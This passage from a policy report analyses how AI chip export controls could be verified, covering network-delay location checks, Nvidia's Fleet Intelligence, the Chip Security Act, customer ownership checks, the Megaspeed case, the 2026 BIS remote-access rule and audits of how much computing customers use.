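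A sample of 24 chips is tiny compared with the millions a working system would have to tell apart, and nobody yet knows how stable the fingerprints are as chips age or change temperature. Timing looks like the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas the signal travels for only milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km at fibre speed. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and say that the method needs repeated testing by people trying to break it.

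Landmarks are ordinary servers, and an attacker who takes one over can make it report false times. In work that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. The simple distance test is more vulnerable in one respect, because a single dishonest landmark can clear a chip if the verifier accepts the shortest distance that any landmark reports. Requiring two or more independent landmarks to agree would help. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a way to prove locations from internet delays even when a large fraction of the participants cheat. Servers close to a suspect region give tighter limits on a chip's location but are easier for that region's security services to reach.

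How accurate the "high" rating is depends on the opponent. It is meant to cover state-linked buyers, but IAPS expects motivated and sophisticated adversaries to get round delay checks, and compares the checks to an email spam filter. The rating seems about right for commercial smugglers. They now need little more than false papers, but to defeat delay checks they would have to break into thousands of chips one at a time, because every chip has a different key. The rating seems less accurate for a state with good laboratories and a few especially valuable chips.

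### Cost and the H100 prototype

Cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but even the highest is small for this industry. In 2024, IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. It assumed at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, installing three dozen servers and running them for three years would cost about $810,000.

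Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the chips' new firmware (their built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark range matches an IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even $12.5 million is about 2.5 per cent of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the test, which could easily be the larger expense.

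Developers have built a prototype for the H100. It used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype successful but "rudimentary". It shows that an existing chip can answer these challenges without new hardware, but not how accurate a worldwide network would be or how well it would withstand an owner's attempts to cheat.

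Estimates of how long this would take also vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the firmware could take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the whole method to take about a year. Scher and Thiergart also rate its feasibility as high, but allow two to four years.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a tool that data-centre operators install to monitor the health, performance and inventory of their chips. According to TRT World, it uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, which can prove a chip's identity to an outsider, and estimates location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones.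 Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* describes the expected accuracy as similar to that of other internet-based services.

The software was optional at first, which limited its value against smuggling. An honest operator might install it for the performance data, but a company planning to resell its chips in China had a strong reason not to.

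On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of the neoclouds' chips for Commerce Department audits, and will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

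That is a useful large trial, but it covers a small share of the few million cutting-edge chips that Harack and colleagues think exist. The new rule could apply to a cloud company such as Megaspeed, but apparently not to a shell company that buys servers only to resell them. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply.

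Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays and holds the results, but because it also sells the chips, it has an incentive not to scrutinize a large customer too closely. BIS could reduce that problem by running some of the servers itself and comparing its results with Nvidia's.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

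*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would choose. The options include delay measurement and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the Act could become law without delay measurement ever being used.

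Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest operator could have time to prepare. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that this weakness is real.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence act, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century.

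### Industry objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other trade groups had asked Congress for a full feasibility review before it legislated. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that Nvidia has itself described software-based location checks as technically feasible. Infobae reports in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him the same in private, though never in writing, and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

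Nvidia has since made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, which largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call tracking untested when the owner wants to deceive the system. The Action Fund's precision figure of about 50 miles (80 km) looks optimistic as a general estimate. It matches the 79 km measured where landmarks were dense, but not the 298 km measured elsewhere.

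Nvidia and other critics also worry about hidden access and remote shutdown, and Chinese regulators have raised similar suspicions about Nvidia's chips. The Action Fund points to a clause that rules out interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. Delay checks also do not need access to the customer's data or models. Companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

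That answer describes this bill well, but a foreign buyer may still wonder what rules will follow it, because Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027. It would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before going online.

Trade groups also point out that data centres cut off from the internet cannot answer pings. Supporters reply that such sites could use audits or certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. These alternatives meet the legal objection, but they bring back the cost and weaknesses of physical inspections at sites that may be among the most sensitive.

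The dispute over exports is harder to settle. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that tracking would repeat a mistake Congress made in 1998, when it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of American parts. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But Nvidia's sales there were already restricted, and no tracking law was in place, so Huawei's growth is weak evidence about whether a Malaysian buyer would reject a chip because it answers pings.

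Supporters of the bill think tracking would help exports, because a government that cannot locate chips will restrict sales to whole regions instead. The United States has imposed a licence requirement on several Southeast Asian countries because of diversion, which gives this argument some support. But foreign buyers would benefit only if the United States relaxed such requirements for those who accept tracking.

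## Identifying who owns the chips and who rents them

Even if a chip passes every inspection and location test, its owner can rent it out over the internet to a company that could never have bought it. To find out who is using the chip, the sending state has to identify the companies that own or rent it, and there may be several.

### Five companies around one chip

In a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, BIS recognised that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips in it, manage their digital security and use their computing power (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Five roles matter most for export checks, and a different company fills each one in the invented example below.

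| Role | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Pays for the chips and owns them | A Malaysian leasing company |
| Operator | Runs the data centre that houses them | A Japanese-owned firm in Johor, Malaysia |
| Intermediary | Resells computing power or arranges deals between others | A cloud reseller in Singapore |
| Tenant | Rents the computing power and uses it | An AI company in Jakarta |
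| Ultimate parent | Stands at the top of the tenant's chain of ownership | A technology group in Shenzhen |

The leasing company buys 1,000 H100s from a distributor and installs them in the operator's building. It rents them all to the reseller, which rents them to the Jakarta company. The Shenzhen group owns the Jakarta company through a holding company in another country.

Nobody in this chain has to lie, since the distributor knows the leasing company, the operator knows whose machines are in its racks, and the reseller knows who pays its invoices. An inspector in Johor would find 1,000 genuine chips in the right place, even though the tenant counts as Chinese under American rules because of its ultimate parent.

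Identifying the parties is easier when one company fills several roles. A large cloud company that buys the chips, runs the building and rents directly to users only has to identify the tenant and the tenant's parent company.

### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check is a seller's inquiry into a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. Banks have long used such checks to prevent money laundering. A chip seller or cloud company starts by asking for the customer's registration papers and a list of its shareholders. It then looks up the owners of each corporate shareholder until it reaches a company or person that nobody else controls. In the example, the reseller would have to look up the holding company's owners to find the Shenzhen group.

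The seller then screens the names and addresses against government lists. The most important list for chips is the Entity List, on which the US Commerce Department names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export rules. The seller also looks for warning signs, known in export law as "red flags", such as a company founded last month that orders $100 million of servers, or a delivery address that turns out to be a shop.

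Whether a seller has broken the law often depends on what it knew. The National Law Review notes that "knowledge" in American export rules includes being aware that something is highly likely. Officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out, so a distributor that suspects the leasing company is a front for the Shenzhen group cannot protect itself by asking no questions. But if it asks sensible questions and has no reason to doubt the false answers, it probably hasn't broken this kind of rule, even if the chips end up serving the Shenzhen group.

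An auditor can test these checks by repeating some of them. The sample is best drawn from the operator's billing records, because its customer files would leave out any customer without a file. For each customer chosen, the auditor gets ownership records directly from the company registry and compares the tenant named in the contract with whoever pays the bills. An operator can only put such questions to its tenants, and through them to their customers, if its contracts allow it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, advises operators to prohibit resale to restricted customers and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a tenant.

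### Why well-resourced buyers pass

List screening finds only organisations that officials have already identified. A company can register a new subsidiary within days, while an investigation that leads to a listing can take years. Screening is therefore effective against buyers who order under a listed name or reuse a listed company's address or director.

Ownership records show who holds a company's shares, but not necessarily who makes its decisions. Suppose the Shenzhen group owns no part of the Jakarta company but lends it the money for its rent, under a contract that lets the group choose the company's managers. The registry would show only Indonesian shareholders. A seller would have to see the loan contract to learn that the group controls the company, and the company has no reason to volunteer it.

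A well-funded buyer can also remove many of the warning signs. The shell company in the Texas smuggling case had almost no assets, which a modest inquiry could have revealed. A buyer with more money can rent a real office, hire engineers, publish audited accounts and serve some genuine local customers. Many honest start-ups also look suspicious because they are new, they spend heavily and their investors often prefer privacy. A seller that refused every such customer would lose a lot of lawful business, so it has a commercial reason to accept a plausible explanation.

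### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. According to Barik's *Jensen Huang Row*, it grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, and was originally called 7Road International. It took its current name in 2023 and offers computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

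The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an official chronology of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges.

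On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake and denies ever diverting restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

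The more serious claims about Megaspeed remain allegations. In October 2025, The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that American officials were examining whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get round export restrictions. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of that investigation, adds that most of Megaspeed's chips came through the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had penalised for supplying technology to the military. The reporters traced Megaspeed's addresses to a data centre and a shopping centre in Malaysia, a deserted office in Singapore and a run-down shop outside Kuala Lumpur. Other reports allege that Alibaba financed Megaspeed.

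Who controls Megaspeed is disputed. C4ADS, the group that traced chip shipments through trade data, also studied Megaspeed's corporate records. It concluded that Alice Huang became the controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*. Gulf News' *Megaspeed investigates Alice Huang links as Jensen Huang faces Congress* cites C4ADS as saying she stayed "practically in control" after handing over leadership near the end of 2023. Megaspeed says she left her executive role in August 2025. American officials reportedly suspect her of spying for China, an accusation the Chinese government calls baseless.

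Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export rules. Nvidia told The New York Times in 2025 that it had visited the company's sites and found no evidence of smuggling, and that Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders. Even if all of this is true, it does not establish who used the chips. Renting them to Chinese companies was also not clearly illegal at the time.

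The company had recently separated from a Chinese firm, and it soon spent about $2 billion on Nvidia products. An ordinary know-your-customer check should have found both facts, and they were good reasons to investigate further, but they could not show who rented the chips. American investigators have had two years, Nvidia's sales records and an interview with the chief executive, far more than a distributor's compliance department has to work with, and they still publicly claim only a risk of diversion.

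Cutting off a suspect customer may also be hard. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, allegedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* repeats this claim from The New York Times and includes Nvidia's reply that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments.

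Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the Entity List entry will barely affect Megaspeed's chip purchases, because most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan and BIS left out an extra designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that advanced AI chips already fall under American rules wherever they are made, so BIS will normally refuse Megaspeed a licence for them. Tom's Hardware seems right about advanced chips, and the omission matters mainly for weaker ones.

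### The November 2026 rule

Until 19 November 2026, a chip seller could treat a data centre's tenants as the data centre's responsibility. On that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force an interim final rule on remote access, which applies at once but which the agency may revise after taking comments. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

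The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, under these conditions:

1. The chips are going to a data centre in any foreign country.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for certain companies.
3. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. (Katten lists 24 such countries, while the National Law Review counts 22.)
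4. The exporter has "knowledge" of this.

BIS decides on rental applications case by case. Katten notes that direct sales to the same companies still face a presumption of denial, with a limited exception for weaker chips. Renting therefore gets a more lenient review than buying, which is consistent with senders keeping more control over machines they rent out.

The H100's TPP is 15,832 to the nearest whole number, so the threshold comes to

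12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96, or 758 chips.

At eight chips per server, 758 H100s fit in 95 servers. With Nvidia's newer B300, whose TPP is about 54,000, the National Law Review calculates that 223 chips reach the threshold. At full load, 758 H100s draw only about 0.53 megawatts before cooling. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a tenant can now reach the threshold in a small part of a building that falls below that earlier mark.

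The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several of its own sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as ones networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. As worded, the limit also appears to apply to the combined access of all restricted companies at a site, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed it.

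### The duty to ask and keep records

The rule makes sellers responsible for learning about their customers' customers. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

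This presumption is the rule's most useful addition to earlier practice. In the Johor example, the distributor would have to ask the leasing company and the operator about tenants, and they would have to ask the reseller. A reseller that refused to name its customers, perhaps because it had promised them confidentiality, would endanger the sale. The 1,000 H100s total about 15.8 million TPP, so the distributor would need a licence once it learned that the tenant's parent was in Shenzhen. However, the presumption only helps when information is withheld. If the reseller invented an Indonesian owner and had convincing papers, the sale could go ahead.

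If a data centre begins to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP from chips it already has, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. Whoever holds the chips then needs authorisation, even if they took no part in the original import. Exporters who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this obligation.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one risk losing future chip deliveries.

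### Exemptions and the five countries

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, pictures or other new content does not qualify. Katten warns that the rule's legal text and preamble contradict each other. The legal text sets no time limit on the exemption, but in the preamble BIS gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

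The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can do both jobs. A customer could use a chip to rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, so its declared purpose is weak evidence of actual use. Checking that purpose requires some evidence of what the chips compute.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement when deciding on applications. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

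Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need the five-country licence. Instead, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report that names the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local competitors, because a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor has to wait for a licence that an American company building the same data centre does not need.

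WilmerHale notes that the remote-access control has no such exemption for data centres run by American companies, so the American company in Johor could import its chips freely but would need authorisation to rent 758 of them to a Chinese customer.

The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without needing a licence under it. This fits poorly with the aim of limiting China's access to computing power, although American authorities can at least enter a building in Virginia and question its operator.

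### A customer with several providers

Suppose a Chinese company wants 12,000 H100s, roughly enough to do 10^26 operations in 100 days at full speed. It rents 750 from each of 16 providers in different countries. Each provider supplies 750 × 15,832 ≈ 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit.

If the providers are unconnected and the company uses each cluster separately, the new threshold applies to none of them. The company could serve a finished model to users this way, since each cluster can hold its own copies. It could also run many separate experiments.

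A single training run across all 16 clusters is a harder case. The customer would have to link the sites to share one workload, and the sites might then meet the definition of linked data centres. But each provider would see only 750 chips exchanging data with addresses elsewhere. It would probably not know about the other 15 contracts, so it might not be liable. The slow connections between sites would reduce the run's speed somewhat, but Scher and Thiergart consider training across several sites possible.

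A 2023 rule covers part of this gap. BIS now reads it as already requiring a licence when a restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing power. Renting 750 of a provider's 1,000 H100s would exceed that limit, whatever the provider's total TPP. To stay within that limit, the Chinese company would need 16 providers with at least 1,500 chips each. This would take more effort, but a large technology group could easily manage it.

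TPP also measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once, not the total computing they do. Renting 12,000 H100s for one day would exceed it, but renting 757 for a year would not, even though that provides about 23 times as much computing.

Closing the gap would require someone to add up a customer's rentals across providers. The monthly reports to BIS cover hardware shipments, not rental contracts, and competing cloud companies do not normally share customer lists. A shared register of large tenants could make this possible, but a customer could still divide its contracts among subsidiaries with hidden owners.

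### A model trained for someone else

In the next case, a Singaporean start-up with only local shareholders rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand. It uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing, which never logs in to the machines.

On paper, the rule's licence requirement extends to customers outside the restricted countries who train models for a restricted company, take part in training them or provide models to such a company. BIS says this in the preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes. The requirement applies only if the exporter has reason to know about the arrangement.

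That reason will often be missing. The start-up would pass an ownership check honestly, because no Chinese company owns or controls it. The decisive document is its contract with the Beijing company, which neither the chip seller nor the data centre would normally see. Katten advises having tenants state what they will use the chips for, including any model training. A written statement gives the operator some legal protection and grounds for ending the tenant's contract, but the operator still has to rely on the tenant to tell the truth.

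The words "providing models to" may also cover more than the Singaporean case. A start-up could train a model for its own use and later sell access to customers worldwide, including one in Shanghai. It is unclear how much of that business it would take to bring its data centre under the rule, or how a chip seller could foresee it when delivering the chips. An exporter that read the rule most broadly would also have to ask about the tenant's customers, who are three or four contracts removed from its own.

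Some projects are much easier to judge. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report about A201, a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027. It would reportedly hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers and supply a large Chinese technology company. Even at $100,000 a chip, $200 million buys 2,000 chips, several times what the threshold allows. If the report is accurate, the project needs a licence. This rule can catch this kind of customer, a single large tenant known to the operator.

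### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS regulates goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it previously advised that renting out computing power does not count as exporting any of them. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the new rule.

BIS bases its case for the new control on the chips themselves, which remain subject to American rules after export. It has long restricted what foreign holders may do with such goods. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On this view, an operator that puts its chips to a prohibited use has made a transfer, even if the chips do not move or change owners.

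Critics can point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to technologies such as AI chips. BIS urged Congress to pass it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, and Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority. The bill won some support in both parties but has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

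Agencies sometimes ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit, so BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked the power. Its position is strongest when an exporter ships new chips to a data centre and knows who will use them, because a physical export takes place, and weakest when an operator in another country merely signs a new tenant. WilmerHale also notes that BIS never identifies which existing prohibition the licences for current customers would lift. BIS may not need to win that argument to influence operators, because its power to refuse them future chips is much less doubtful.

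BIS also makes a more contentious claim about the past, that the 2023 rule always covered data centres whose computing power went mainly to restricted companies, and it tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "significant but contestable". A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice would have a good defence against any penalty, at least where it had only rented out capacity. Katten recommends that companies speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

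### Reactions from industry and affected states

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they concentrate on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Katten expects the rule to affect banks, which may want to examine a data centre's tenants before lending to it. Nvidia has set up an export control committee, though it did so amid the Megaspeed affair and not only because of the rule.

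Chip suppliers may become stricter than the law requires. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns distributors to expect requests for records about indirect sales, and notes that a supplier can cut off a customer that is not on any official list. A mistaken suspicion could be very costly for an honest data centre that depends on Nvidia, and it might have no public decision to appeal.

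Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, has said that not all of the country's data centres face the new requirement. A few days before the rule, he announced a disclosure plan that would help BIS count chips but would not identify the Chinese customers that sellers must now ask about.

The five governments have a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS considers their export controls and help with enforcement when it decides on licences. BIS has also announced it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. For Malaysia or Thailand, an American decision about a private company's tenants could become a dispute over the country's wider trade with the United States.

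## Checking what the computing power is used for

A chip seller can identify every one of a tenant's shareholders and still not know what the tenant does with the chips. The same H100 can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or help design a weapon, and the server looks the same from outside whichever it is doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn of "a large leap" between locating a data centre and determining how its owner uses it.

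A chip is in only one place at a time, but it can do many different jobs in a day, and these leave no trace unless someone records them. The sending state also wants proof of a negative, that none of the chips did prohibited work. Harack and colleagues point out that a state may need a great deal of evidence to prove it lacks a capability, whereas it can prove it has one by demonstrating it. Operators have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their records, which can contain customers' data, trade secrets and complete models that a thief could copy.

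Checks on use could still benefit both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest that American companies could sell more chips abroad if checks on how they are used replaced restrictions on whole countries. Some American controls already depend on use. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Americans who help train a model may need a licence if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under an American arms embargo.

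### Comparing the stated purpose with the business

The least intrusive check requires no access to the data centre. The customer states its line of business, the work it plans to run and where. An auditor who knows the country compares this statement with company filings, annual reports and accounts. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing power. They would limit the check to customers above a set level of use, and would review that level from time to time so that the check does not gradually extend to every customer.

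As of 2026, exporters collect statements of intended use and must look into orders that do not fit the buyer's business. Independent audits of those statements have only been proposed, as has the BIS website where auditors would file their results.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low", which seems right. A buyer who wants chips for weapons research can set up or acquire a company with an ordinary reason to use a lot of them, such as a video service. The check is more likely to catch buyers without a cover story. It will also raise some false alarms, because an honest laboratory may have only just started using AI heavily.

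### Counting the operations

A cloud company has to track what it supplies in order to bill its customers, so it already holds most of the data for a more informative check. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers use these records to work out how many operations each customer's chips have performed, and that auditors or BIS review the results. The formula is

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips,

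where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach.

Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s, just enough to pass the legal threshold of 12 million TPP, and runs them for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

(989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 758 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The customer has done roughly a ninth as many and would need more than two years to match that total.

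The total shows how much computing was done, but not what it was for. A company that said it was running a small chatbot would have to explain why it used 2.3 × 10^24 operations. If it said it was running a large weather model, the number would look reasonable, even if the company were really simulating weapons.

Even the total amount of computation is approximate. Providers that cannot measure utilisation would estimate it from power consumption or assume a standard figure. If a provider assumes 40 per cent and actual utilisation is 50 per cent, the true total is a quarter higher than the reported one. An auditor who assumes 16-bit numbers when the customer uses 8-bit ones could be out by a factor of two. Such errors would rarely hide a training run ten times larger than the customer had declared, but they could easily make a customer just above a legal limit appear to be below it, or the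 reverse.

Providers would report the totals twice a year, after checking that the chip-hours used by each customer's jobs match its bills. Avellar and Grunewald call this audit "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and they rate it "medium". They also want cloud companies to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

The audit relies on records that the provider compiles itself. Baker and colleagues suggest checking them with sensors such as power meters, which would show whether the chips had been used more heavily than the records indicate. Engineers still have to design sensors for this purpose or find suitable existing ones.

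Power readings are much less useful for identifying the type of work. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state were trying to disguise the work. They think the method is more promising if the operator temporarily lets inspectors see its code, so that the inspectors can learn what power use to expect from each kind of job.

### Why inspectors and operators want different things

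A person or an automated system has to examine the code, data and results to find out what a computation is for. This creates what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the information that proves a state is keeping its promises may also help its rivals.

Fears about what inspectors might learn hindered arms control before AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned civilian biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

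The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse when the information is more sensitive and when inspectors see more of it than they need. Harack and colleagues add that an inspection does a state little harm if foreign intelligence agencies already know everything it would reveal. For AI, Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both propose that computers do most of the examining, in a place where neither side can see the other's secrets, and report only whether the work complied with the rules.

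### Signed records and a shared data centre

The proposed system relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but if the operator later produces a different version, the string will no longer match. In the design by Harack and colleagues, the check would go as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the operator's data centre and then monitor it for tampering.
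2. While the chips work, the hardware produces signed commitments to the code, the inputs and the results. The other side receives the commitments but not the data.
3. The operator later sends the full records, encrypted, to a second data centre that both sides have inspected, preferably in a neutral country.
4. Software there confirms that the records match the commitments and runs tests that both sides have accepted.
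5. The second data centre releases the test results and deletes the records.

Tests could look for prohibited training data or measure what a finished model can do. Scher and Thiergart also suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If an operator claims to have trained a weather model but the repeated calculations give different results, the claim is probably false.

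Part of the technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which hides code and data even from the machine's owner and produces a signature showing which program ran. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing for AI safety tests. The pilot showed that two cooperating organisations could run a test without sharing all their secrets, but checking a state determined to cheat would be much harder.

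Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. A receiving state would have the chips and could try the same physical attacks that threaten location checks. As an alternative, Baker and colleagues, like Harack and colleagues, propose devices that record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could examine these devices more easily than the chips, but the devices and the software to interpret their recordings need further research.

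The shared data centre is also only a proposal. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but admit that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald listed ten checks that they thought could be ready within about a year, and no version of this system is among them.

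Some kinds of work would be hard to check even if the data centre existed. Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different final digits, and a dishonest operator could hide data in those digits. A model that uses the internet creates a larger problem, because it can send and receive data while it works. Harack and colleagues warn that this kind of work may be impossible to verify. Many AI systems now search the web and operate other software, so the problem could affect a lot of ordinary use.

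### How much unexplained time is acceptable

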